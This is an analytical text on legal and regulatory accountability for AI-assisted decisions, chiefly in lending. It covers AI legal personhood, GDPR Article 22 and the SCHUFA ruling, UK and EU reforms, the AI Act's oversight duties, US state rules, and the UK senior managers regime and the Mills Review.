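A company has assets, directors whom a court can question, and owners who lose money when it pays a fine, which weakens the comparison with AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* likewise describes an organisation's responsibility as traceable to that of human beings. An AI system would have assets only if someone gave it some.

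Suppose the law made an AI lending agent a legal person with a fund of €1 million, and the agent caused €5 million of harm. If the bank and the provider remained liable for the other €4 million, personhood would have achieved little that compulsory insurance could not. If they were not liable, the victims would bear that loss. Companies can leave victims with losses in the same way by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with almost no money, which is one reason why regulators make banks hold capital. This case against electronic personhood depends on who would pay and who would have a reason to prevent harm, so it does not prove that no future system could qualify.

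Leo XIV (2026) also opposed legal personhood for AI in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He warned that legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity" (English text in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He also said that machines feel neither joy nor pain and do not know from within what responsibility means. This does not by itself rule out legal personhood, because the same is true of companies, which are legal persons. His warning about injured people is the stronger argument, and it does not depend on any view of machine consciousness.

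Some US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws rule out holding the AI system itself liable, but leave open which of the people and companies involved should pay.

### Delegating a task without delegating accountability

Organisations delegate tasks all the time. In the night-shift case, the support worker was supposed to check the patient's vital signs, but the nurse in charge still had to make sure that somebody did. Danaher reports a similar argument by Sven Nyholm that people can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, even without controlling the immediate cause, and that the same can hold for machines they supervise.

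Delegating a task does not transfer accountability for it, because that accountability is owed to someone outside the delegation. A man who owes his neighbour €100 can ask a friend to deliver the money. If the friend loses it on the way, the man still owes €100, unless the neighbour has agreed to seek payment from the friend instead. A bank can likewise use a supplier's software to score applicants, but it must still explain a refusal to them or to its regulator unless the law, or in some matters the person owed the duty, releases it. Some legislatures have instead barred defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

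This distinction shows that a step is missing from the argument attributed to IBM that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The line's origin is still unverified. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) cites only a tweet from a computer science laboratory at MIT, so the line is not good evidence of what IBM taught in 1979.

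A computer's inability to be held accountable does not by itself disqualify it from making a decision, because the party that makes a decision need not be the one that answers for it. Organisations routinely separate the two, as when a bank answers for a loan that a junior employee approved. A bank that lets a computer approve loans must still settle in advance who will answer for those decisions, and give that person enough knowledge and authority to make this fair.

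There may be other reasons to keep people in control of a decision. Leo XIV argued that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight, because a person on a list of suspects risks being reduced to a piece of data. That concern would remain even if everyone knew which official was responsible for the list.

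## When does the law treat a decision as human?

Suppose a clerk at an online lender has to confirm every loan decision that a model recommends. She handles 400 applications in an eight-hour shift, so she has at most 72 seconds for each. Her screen shows the score and the recommendation, but no payslips or bank statements. She needs her manager's permission to reject a recommendation, and she has never asked for it.

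Even if an employee signs off every lending decision, the law may still treat those decisions as automated. If it does, applicants may gain a right to an explanation or a proper review, and in the European Union the lender may have acted illegally. Legislators set different tests for what counts as automated, and several have changed theirs, or tried to, since 2025.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, while a bad film recommendation would not be significant enough to qualify.

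An organisation may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

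Article 22 applies even if nobody invokes it, although it is worded as a right. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle. A lender that automates refusals without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends largely on the word "solely". Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) interprets it as meaning without meaningful human involvement in the decision. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a person must actually intervene and have real authority to decide, so a purely formal confirmation is not enough. A lender can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a real review, but not by just adding a signature.

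### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

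On that view, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker. The German court that referred the case to Luxembourg saw this as a gap in legal protection.

The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA could therefore be bound by Article 22 even though it never refused anyone a loan. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, in which a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

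Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, think some regulators have read too much into the ruling. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the two lawyers argue that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders also give significant weight to other factors. In their experience, credit agencies usually include this instruction in their contracts with lenders, so the lawyers question the court's factual premise.

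However, a lender's decisions are better evidence than its contract, which shows only what it promised to do. If 1,000 applicants have poor scores and the lender refuses 990 of them, it draws strongly on the score whatever the contract requires. If it looks at their incomes and refuses only 600, the agency has a much better argument that the lender does not draw strongly on the score. The court did not set a percentage, so agencies and lenders have to judge the cases in between.

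A credit agency that falls under Article 22 may also struggle to qualify for an exception. It usually has no contract with the applicant, and the applicant's consent is doubtful if refusing means going without a loan. The German court thought only national law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and it seriously doubted that the German statute did, because the statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies create them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

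### What explanation does the applicant get?

When Article 22 applies, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR's right of access. The CJEU explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why.

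The court held that the company responsible for the automated assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm or a complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may. For example, the company might tell the loan applicant with a 12% estimated risk of default that if she had owed €3,000 less on her credit cards, the estimate would have been 8% and the lender would have approved the loan.

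Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. If a company believes an answer would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. SCHUFA's general appeal to secrecy would not be enough.

Mike (2026), writing about Article 22 after SCHUFA, concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for people to contest decisions, but insufficient without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the result. For example, an applicant may learn that an old debt lowered her score and prove that the debt belonged to someone else, but she still needs an employee who can correct the record and reopen her application.

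### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions on the three existing grounds. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows the Commission's wording, marked up for negotiations between member states.

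The more important change concerned contracts. On a strict reading, automating a loan decision is not necessary for the contract if the lender employs 40 loan officers who could assess every application. The Commission's text would allow the lender to rely on the contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

Business groups welcomed the proposal. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2026) argues that the current ambiguity threatens compliance and innovation, and that an authorisation based on three explicit grounds would fit better with the AI Act. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. Both could be right, since the change could make the rule clearer and also give applicants less protection.

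The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the amendment from its first compromise text in February 2026, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported with approval. The Council restored a milder version in April. According to its *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators, the new draft kept the prohibition, the wording about a right and the three exceptions. It moved the Commission's point about contracts into a recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation. For the lender with 40 loan officers, the recital could matter almost as much as a change to the article.

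A blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the wider package in June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the April wording may not be final.

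None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Parliament expects to do so in February 2027. Until the institutions agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

### The United Kingdom now permits what it used to prohibit

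The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox (2026), *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

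The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). A lender that uses no sensitive data no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell applicants about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* contrasts these relaxed rules with the stricter ones for sensitive data. An insurer that sets prices from medical records, for example, would face the stricter rules.

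The reform gives lenders a reason to move staff from reviewing every application to handling challenges. If a lender spends five minutes reviewing each of 400 applications a day, it needs about 33 hours of staff time. If it automates all 400 decisions and five applicants challenge theirs, it can spend an hour on each challenge and use only five hours. Those five people may get a much better review than anyone did before. However, a wrongly refused applicant who does not realise that something went wrong, or has no time to complain, gets no review.

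On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which covers tools that organisations build and tools they buy. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers are expected to have a person who is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change the outcome. A weekly audit of past refusals would not meet this test because those decisions would already have taken effect.

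Organisations apparently find the standard hard to apply. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and the ICO's separate study of recruitment raised similar concerns. The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The draft shows how the ICO interprets the law, but the courts may disagree.

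### The AI Act requires oversight whoever decides

The GDPR and its UK counterpart focus on whether a person really took part in a particular decision, while the EU's AI Act focuses on the system. Under the Act, the people who use a "high-risk" system must be able to oversee it, whether it makes decisions alone or only advises an employee.

The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems normally do. A lender therefore can't take its scoring model out of the high-risk category by having a clerk review the scores.

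Article 14 sets out what the system must make possible. To the extent that it is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is working abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

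The provider must build the necessary measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

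This division helps to identify who has failed. If the provider supplies an override button and explains when the score is unreliable, but the lender forbids its clerks to press the button, only the lender has failed. If the lender gives its clerks full authority but the software displays a score with no information about its limits, the provider has probably failed. In other cases both may be at fault. Regulators enforce these duties, but whether an injured customer receives compensation depends on other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

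Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, a person on the loop could be enough if she is really able to intervene.

Lenders do not have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them a few days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

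White & Case explain that businesses needed more time because many technical standards and guidelines were unfinished. EDRi objects that the EU weakened the Act before many of its key safeguards took effect, and that this teaches powerful companies to wait and then call a rule too difficult. The delay does not suspend the GDPR, so a European lender that automates loan refusals today must still comply with its Article 22, even though Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will not bind the lender for another year.

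### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, although federal laws on credit and discrimination apply to automated decisions too. Some states have written their own rules.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

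The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They define human involvement in unusual detail. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

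An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a key factor. The regulator removed this provision after objections. As a result, a reviewer in California can rely heavily on a score and her decision still counts as human, as long as she does the required analysis. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the lenders' heavy reliance on the score was enough to make the score itself a decision.

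A business covered by the California rules must notify people before it uses the technology and, on request, explain how it reached a decision about them. It must usually let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The exemption applies to much of what a lender collects from loan applicants, but the lender's hiring software is more likely to fall under the rules.

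Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a broader test, covering systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A factor could be substantial if it helped to make the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so a system that produced credit scores would still be covered even if a person conscientiously reviewed each decision. Companies using such systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give reasons for an adverse decision and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

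The Act was controversial from the start, and in 2025 the Colorado legislature postponed its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers argued about rewriting it. The 2024 wording is useful for comparing how laws distinguish human decisions from automated ones, but it is not a reliable guide to a company's current duties in the state.

### The clerk under each law

The clerk with 72 seconds per application would fare as follows.

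| Law | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person with genuine authority actually intervenes | Automated; unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Whether human involvement in taking the decision is meaningful | Automated; generally lawful without sensitive data if the lender provides the safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the system can be overseen, and whether the overseer has competence, training, authority and support | High-risk in any case; from December 2027 the lender would probably breach Article 26 |
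| California's rules | Whether the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Automated, if the rules cover the data; notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 wording | Whether the score is a substantial factor | Covered, and a better review would not change this |

If the lender now lets her reject recommendations without asking her manager, that removes one obvious breach of the AI Act, but she still sees only a score and a recommendation. She would not meet the Californian requirement to analyse other relevant information, and a European regulator could still regard her approval as a formality. She also needs the applicant's documents, training in what the score means, and enough time to use both.

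With those changes, the decisions could count as human under the GDPR, the UK rules and the Californian rules, even if she agreed with the model every time. None of these laws requires a minimum number of disagreements. Still, an unbroken record of agreement is a warning sign. If a careful reviewer would disagree with the model in 2% of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that she would agree 400 times in a row is 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 1 in 3,200. The lender would need to explain why a careful reviewer would disagree with its model much less often than that, or why its clerk never finds anything wrong.

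If the lender buys the score from a credit agency, improving the clerk's review may also affect whether Article 22 covers the agency. While the clerk approves every recommendation, the lender draws strongly on the score, so the agency is making automated decisions under the SCHUFA ruling. Once her own analysis regularly leads to different outcomes, the agency can argue that Article 22 no longer covers it. A better review might therefore remove the applicant's right, under the rules on automated decisions, to demand the logic behind the score.

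The AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, even if those decisions are not solely automated. The deployer has to provide the explanation, however, so a lender that buys credit scores from an agency must get enough information from the agency to do so.

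## Whom do financial regulators hold to account?

If the clerk with 72 seconds per application works for a British lender, the data protection regulator will ask whether her review was meaningful. Financial regulators will also ask which executive ran that part of the business and what that executive did to keep it within the rules.

The United Kingdom has two main financial regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Both apply the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. It followed a financial crisis in which regulators had struggled to hold senior executives responsible for failures.

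### Named managers and reasonable steps

Under the regime, a firm divides its main activities among senior managers, whom a regulator must approve. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what she answers for, such as retail lending. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff are fit to do their jobs, if those jobs could seriously harm customers or the firm.

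Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement, she was responsible for the activity concerned, and she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The regulator has to prove all three conditions, so she is not automatically liable for everything that goes wrong in her area. If it proves them, it can fine her or ban her from the industry.

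The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second route to liability, through the regulators' conduct rules. The rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulatory standards. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, she must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

### When a lending model goes wrong

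Suppose a lender buys a model to estimate how much each applicant can afford to repay. In March the vendor installs a new version, which counts one-off overtime pay as regular salary. The lender handles 400 applications a day, and its approval rate rises from 40% to 52%. Over the next 30 working days it makes 1,440 more loans than usual, 900 of them to people who cannot afford the repayments.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds the lender to account first. Its rules require whoever lends the money to assess whether the customer can afford the loan, and a breach is not excused because a vendor's mistake caused it. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when the firm has outsourced the system.

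An investigator would then turn to the managers. Job titles and duties vary between firms, but a typical division might look like this.

| Senior manager | Area | What the investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail lending | Lending policy and results | Did she notice the jump in approvals, and what did she do about it? |
| Chief risk officer | Testing and approval of models | Did anyone try the new version on applicants with irregular pay? |
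| Chief operations officer | Technology and suppliers | Did the vendor have to announce changes, and could the lender delay them? |
| Chief executive | The whole firm | Did she divide these duties clearly and act on warnings? |

If the head of lending saw the jump in her first weekly report, asked for an explanation and paused the model, she probably took reasonable steps, even though some bad loans had already gone out. She probably did not take reasonable steps if she treated the jump as a sales success. The regulator can pursue several managers over the same failure, so the chief operations officer's poor contract would not excuse the head of lending.

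A person held to account for an AI system could not easily blame the data. WilmerHale reports that the FCA treats the quality and suitability of data as a core conduct risk, not a technical matter, and expects firms to understand where a model's training data came from, what its limits are, and how the model's performance drifts over time.

### Why there is no AI manager

None of these executives is responsible for AI as such. The FCA has consulted on changing this, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. One option was to create a prescribed responsibility for AI, which each firm would have to assign to a senior manager. The others were to add AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or to issue guidance on how their duty to take reasonable steps applies to AI. Most respondents to a joint discussion paper did not think a new prescribed responsibility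 would help, according to the regulators' 2023 summary of the responses.

There is a good argument for leaving things as they are. A model that decides who gets a loan is part of the lending business. A dedicated AI manager would have to answer for loans, fraud alerts, chatbots and the software that screens job applicants, and could not know all of these well. The head of lending could then say that the model was someone else's responsibility.

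However, dividing AI among existing managers can leave nobody responsible for parts of it. Addleshaw Goddard warns that one of the first difficulties is identifying the responsible manager, because many people may be involved. At the imaginary lender, the risk officer might assume that operations checks each update, while operations assumes that risk does. This is the problem of many hands again, but a regulated firm, unlike a loose group of contributors, can write "changes to suppliers' models" into one manager's statement before anything goes wrong.

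The PRA already expects some large banks to make one senior manager responsible for the overall framework for managing model risk. Its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The senior manager answers for how the bank tests and tracks its models, while the head of lending still answers for the loans.

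### The case against rules written for AI

The FCA has repeatedly declined to write special rules for AI. Jessica Rusu, an FCA executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. Its main reason, quoted in A&O Shearman's *Mills review* (2026), is that its existing rules focus on outcomes and already "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI". According to Addleshaw Goddard, these rules include the Consumer Duty, the senior managers regime, SS1/23, and the requirements on outsourcing and on keeping services running.

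A second reason is the speed of change. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive whom its board had asked to review the long-term effects of AI, argued in a speech on 28 January that rules based on outcomes give firms and the regulator more room to adapt than detailed prescriptions do (Mills, 2026, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*). A rule written in 2020 for credit-scoring models would barely have applied to an agent that moves a customer's savings between banks.

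Robodebt suggests a third reason, although the FCA did not rely on it. A law limited to machine learning would not have covered the scheme's averaging rule, but a ban on demanding money that people do not owe would have.

The drawback is that each firm has to work out for itself what a general rule requires of a new kind of system. In the same speech, Mills asked, but did not say, what reasonable steps look like when a model "updates weekly", includes components the firm does not control, or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives.

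The Treasury Committee had pressed the same point eight days earlier, on 20 January, in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). Its inquiry had received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six major AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee criticised a "wait and see" approach and wanted tests of how firms would cope with market shocks set off by automated systems. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

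The committee could get most of this without a new AI statute. A regulator can refuse to write special rules and still explain what its general rules require in particular cases. The FCA did roughly this when it promised examples of good and poor practice.

### The Mills Review and the autonomy spectrum

Mills received 140 written submissions and reported on 6 July. *The Mills Review* (2026) found the existing framework sound and did not propose AI-specific regulation. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), it does not change any rules by itself, because it is a report to the FCA's board and its larger recommendations would need consultation.

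The review describes how a person's role changes as AI takes on more of the work, and estimates where each part of the regulatory framework comes under strain. The table applies the review's five roles to lending, mostly with new examples.

| Human role | Example in lending | Effect on the senior managers regime, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An underwriter asks AI to summarise bank statements | Works effectively |
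| Collaborator | The underwriter and AI work through an applicant's budget together | Works effectively |
| Consultant | AI recommends decisions and the underwriter guides unusual cases | Works effectively, but people may need to challenge the output |
| Approver | AI prepares each loan and the underwriter authorises it | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | AI lends within set limits and the underwriter monitors results | Firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control |

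The approver is a human in the loop and the observer is a human on the loop. Mills therefore expects difficulties even while a person still signs every loan. The review does not treat human oversight as "a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, lack information or rely too readily on the output. It says firms should specify what the reviewer should do, what she sees, when she can step in, how she records a challenge and where she can escalate it. The clerk's employer would not meet most of these requirements.

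The spectrum fits ordinary credit scoring less well. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, and says that adding AI to an already automatic loan assessment has little effect on autonomy, because no person's role changes. This makes sense for tracking how jobs change. But a lender that replaces a simple scorecard with an opaque model may find it much harder to explain its refusals, even though nobody's role has changed. A manager who used only the spectrum to decide which systems to review could miss one of the riskiest.

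At the far end of the spectrum, Mills suggests that the regulator may be unable to identify a person responsible for what an AI system does, or that person may be unable to control it. The review cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's paper on responsibility gaps here, but the regulatory problem is narrower than the philosophical one. A statement of responsibilities always names someone, but the regulator may lack a fair basis for penalising that person, because it must show that she failed to take a reasonable step.

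Mills still wants to keep the regime, and reports that no firm argued for changing its model of accountability. One reason to keep it is deterrence. If a firm expects an aggressive lending system to earn £20 million and bring a £5 million fine, it may treat the fine as a business expense. An executive who could lose her career has a reason to object. Mills calls personal accountability a possible check on "growth at all costs" during a technological race. Personal accountability could also make managers too cautious if they can't tell what would protect them, and the review suggests that clearer guidance would give them more confidence to adopt autonomous systems.

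### What customers expect

For the review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. People were less willing to use AI for personal finance the more independently it acted. While 36% said they would use a tool that assists them, 30% would use one that acts with their permission, and 20% would use one that acts by itself within goals they set. Among people who already used AI, 28% would use a tool that acts by itself in this way.

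Accountability was a large part of respondents' concern. 67% were worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong, and clear protections were the most common condition for using AI more, chosen by 32%. Another 24% said nothing would persuade them to use it more. Yet only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress after following financial advice from a general-purpose AI service.

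These answers concern imagined products, and people may behave differently when a real one saves them money. Because the survey covered AI that customers choose for themselves, it provides much less evidence about how they feel when a lender uses a model to judge them. It does show that many people cannot tell a regulated service from an unregulated one, and the senior managers regime protects them only when they deal with a regulated firm.

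### Are "reasonable steps" still undefined?

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026. *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026) draws them from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026) presents it as a way for firms to find where they need to improve.

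The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page added on 24 November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The senior managers regime cannot reach executives at all of these companies, because a company that only supplies software does not normally need the regulator to approve its managers.

BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the October guidance sheds little light on what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes an accountability gap among senior managers. The Treasury Committee had asked for more than examples. According to Freshfields, it wanted comprehensive, practical guidance on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm.

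Under the statute, "reasonable steps" are those that someone in the manager's position could be expected to take, and the FCA's enforcement guidance lists relevant factors, such as what she knew and how she delegated. Neither specifies whether the head of lending has to understand how the model calculates a score or only know when the score is unreliable. They also don't specify whether she may rely on a vendor's test results, or how much of the testing her staff must repeat after each update.

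The industry disagrees about how much more the FCA should clarify. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, reports in its submission *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* that some members want illustrative, non-binding scenarios, particularly where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Others want further clarification only where there is evidence of a defined problem.

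The FCA could help by publishing a worked scenario, without making it a rule for all AI. The scenario might describe a credit model that changes weekly, a manager who sees approval rates for each type of income, and an operations team that can restore the previous version within an hour. The FCA could then say whether these arrangements are enough for a small lender, and what a large bank should add. A fixed checklist would be worse, because managers could complete it without noticing a new kind of failure. The strongest criticism of the FCA is therefore that it has left too many ordinary cases unexplained, not that it lacks an AI rulebook.

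Non-binding examples can still matter in an investigation, because a manager who ignored a published warning will find it harder to argue that she acted reasonably. In its analysis, Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of firms' use of AI, and advises firms to compare each use with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet the regulator's expectations.

### The American approach

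The United States has no general equivalent of the UK regime for senior managers. US financial rules mostly place duties on the firm, and several apply to AI without mentioning it.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. The lender must give specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit-scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused an applicant therefore cannot comply, and the regulation has no exception for complicated models.

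The required explanation is still thin. Under the official commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how it counted against the applicant. The EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* goes further by requiring a company to explain how it used the person's data.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. In November it moved to remove disparate-impact claims from the regulation, meaning claims that an apparently neutral policy does unjustified harm to a protected group. Neither step abolished the duty to give reasons, which is in the regulation itself. But giving reasons to individual applicants is a poor substitute for comparing outcomes across groups, because each applicant could receive an accurate letter without learning that the model refuses their group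 far more often.

The rules for brokers are closer to the British model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires each broker to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Under Rule 3110, the broker must designate qualified supervisors for each type of business, but it keeps final responsibility itself. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether brokers build the tool or use someone else's. For example, if a broker uses a language model to check employees' emails for misconduct, its procedures should cover the model's reliability and accuracy.

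In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the classic guidance on model risk for banks. They called for "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people with the independence to object and enough influence to bring about changes. They also told banks to include purchased models in their controls, ask vendors for evidence of testing, and plan for the loss of a vendor's model.

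US regulators have been reworking that approach. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require annual model validation and that they could fit the work to their size and risks. The 2011 text is therefore a better guide to the reasoning behind model-risk management than to what an examiner will demand today.

### When the vendor changes the model

Both countries leave the firm accountable for a model it buys. The lender has the relationship with the customer, the permission to lend and the power to choose another supplier. If buying a model transferred accountability to the vendor, a lender could escape its duties by moving its engineers into a separate company and buying their models from it.

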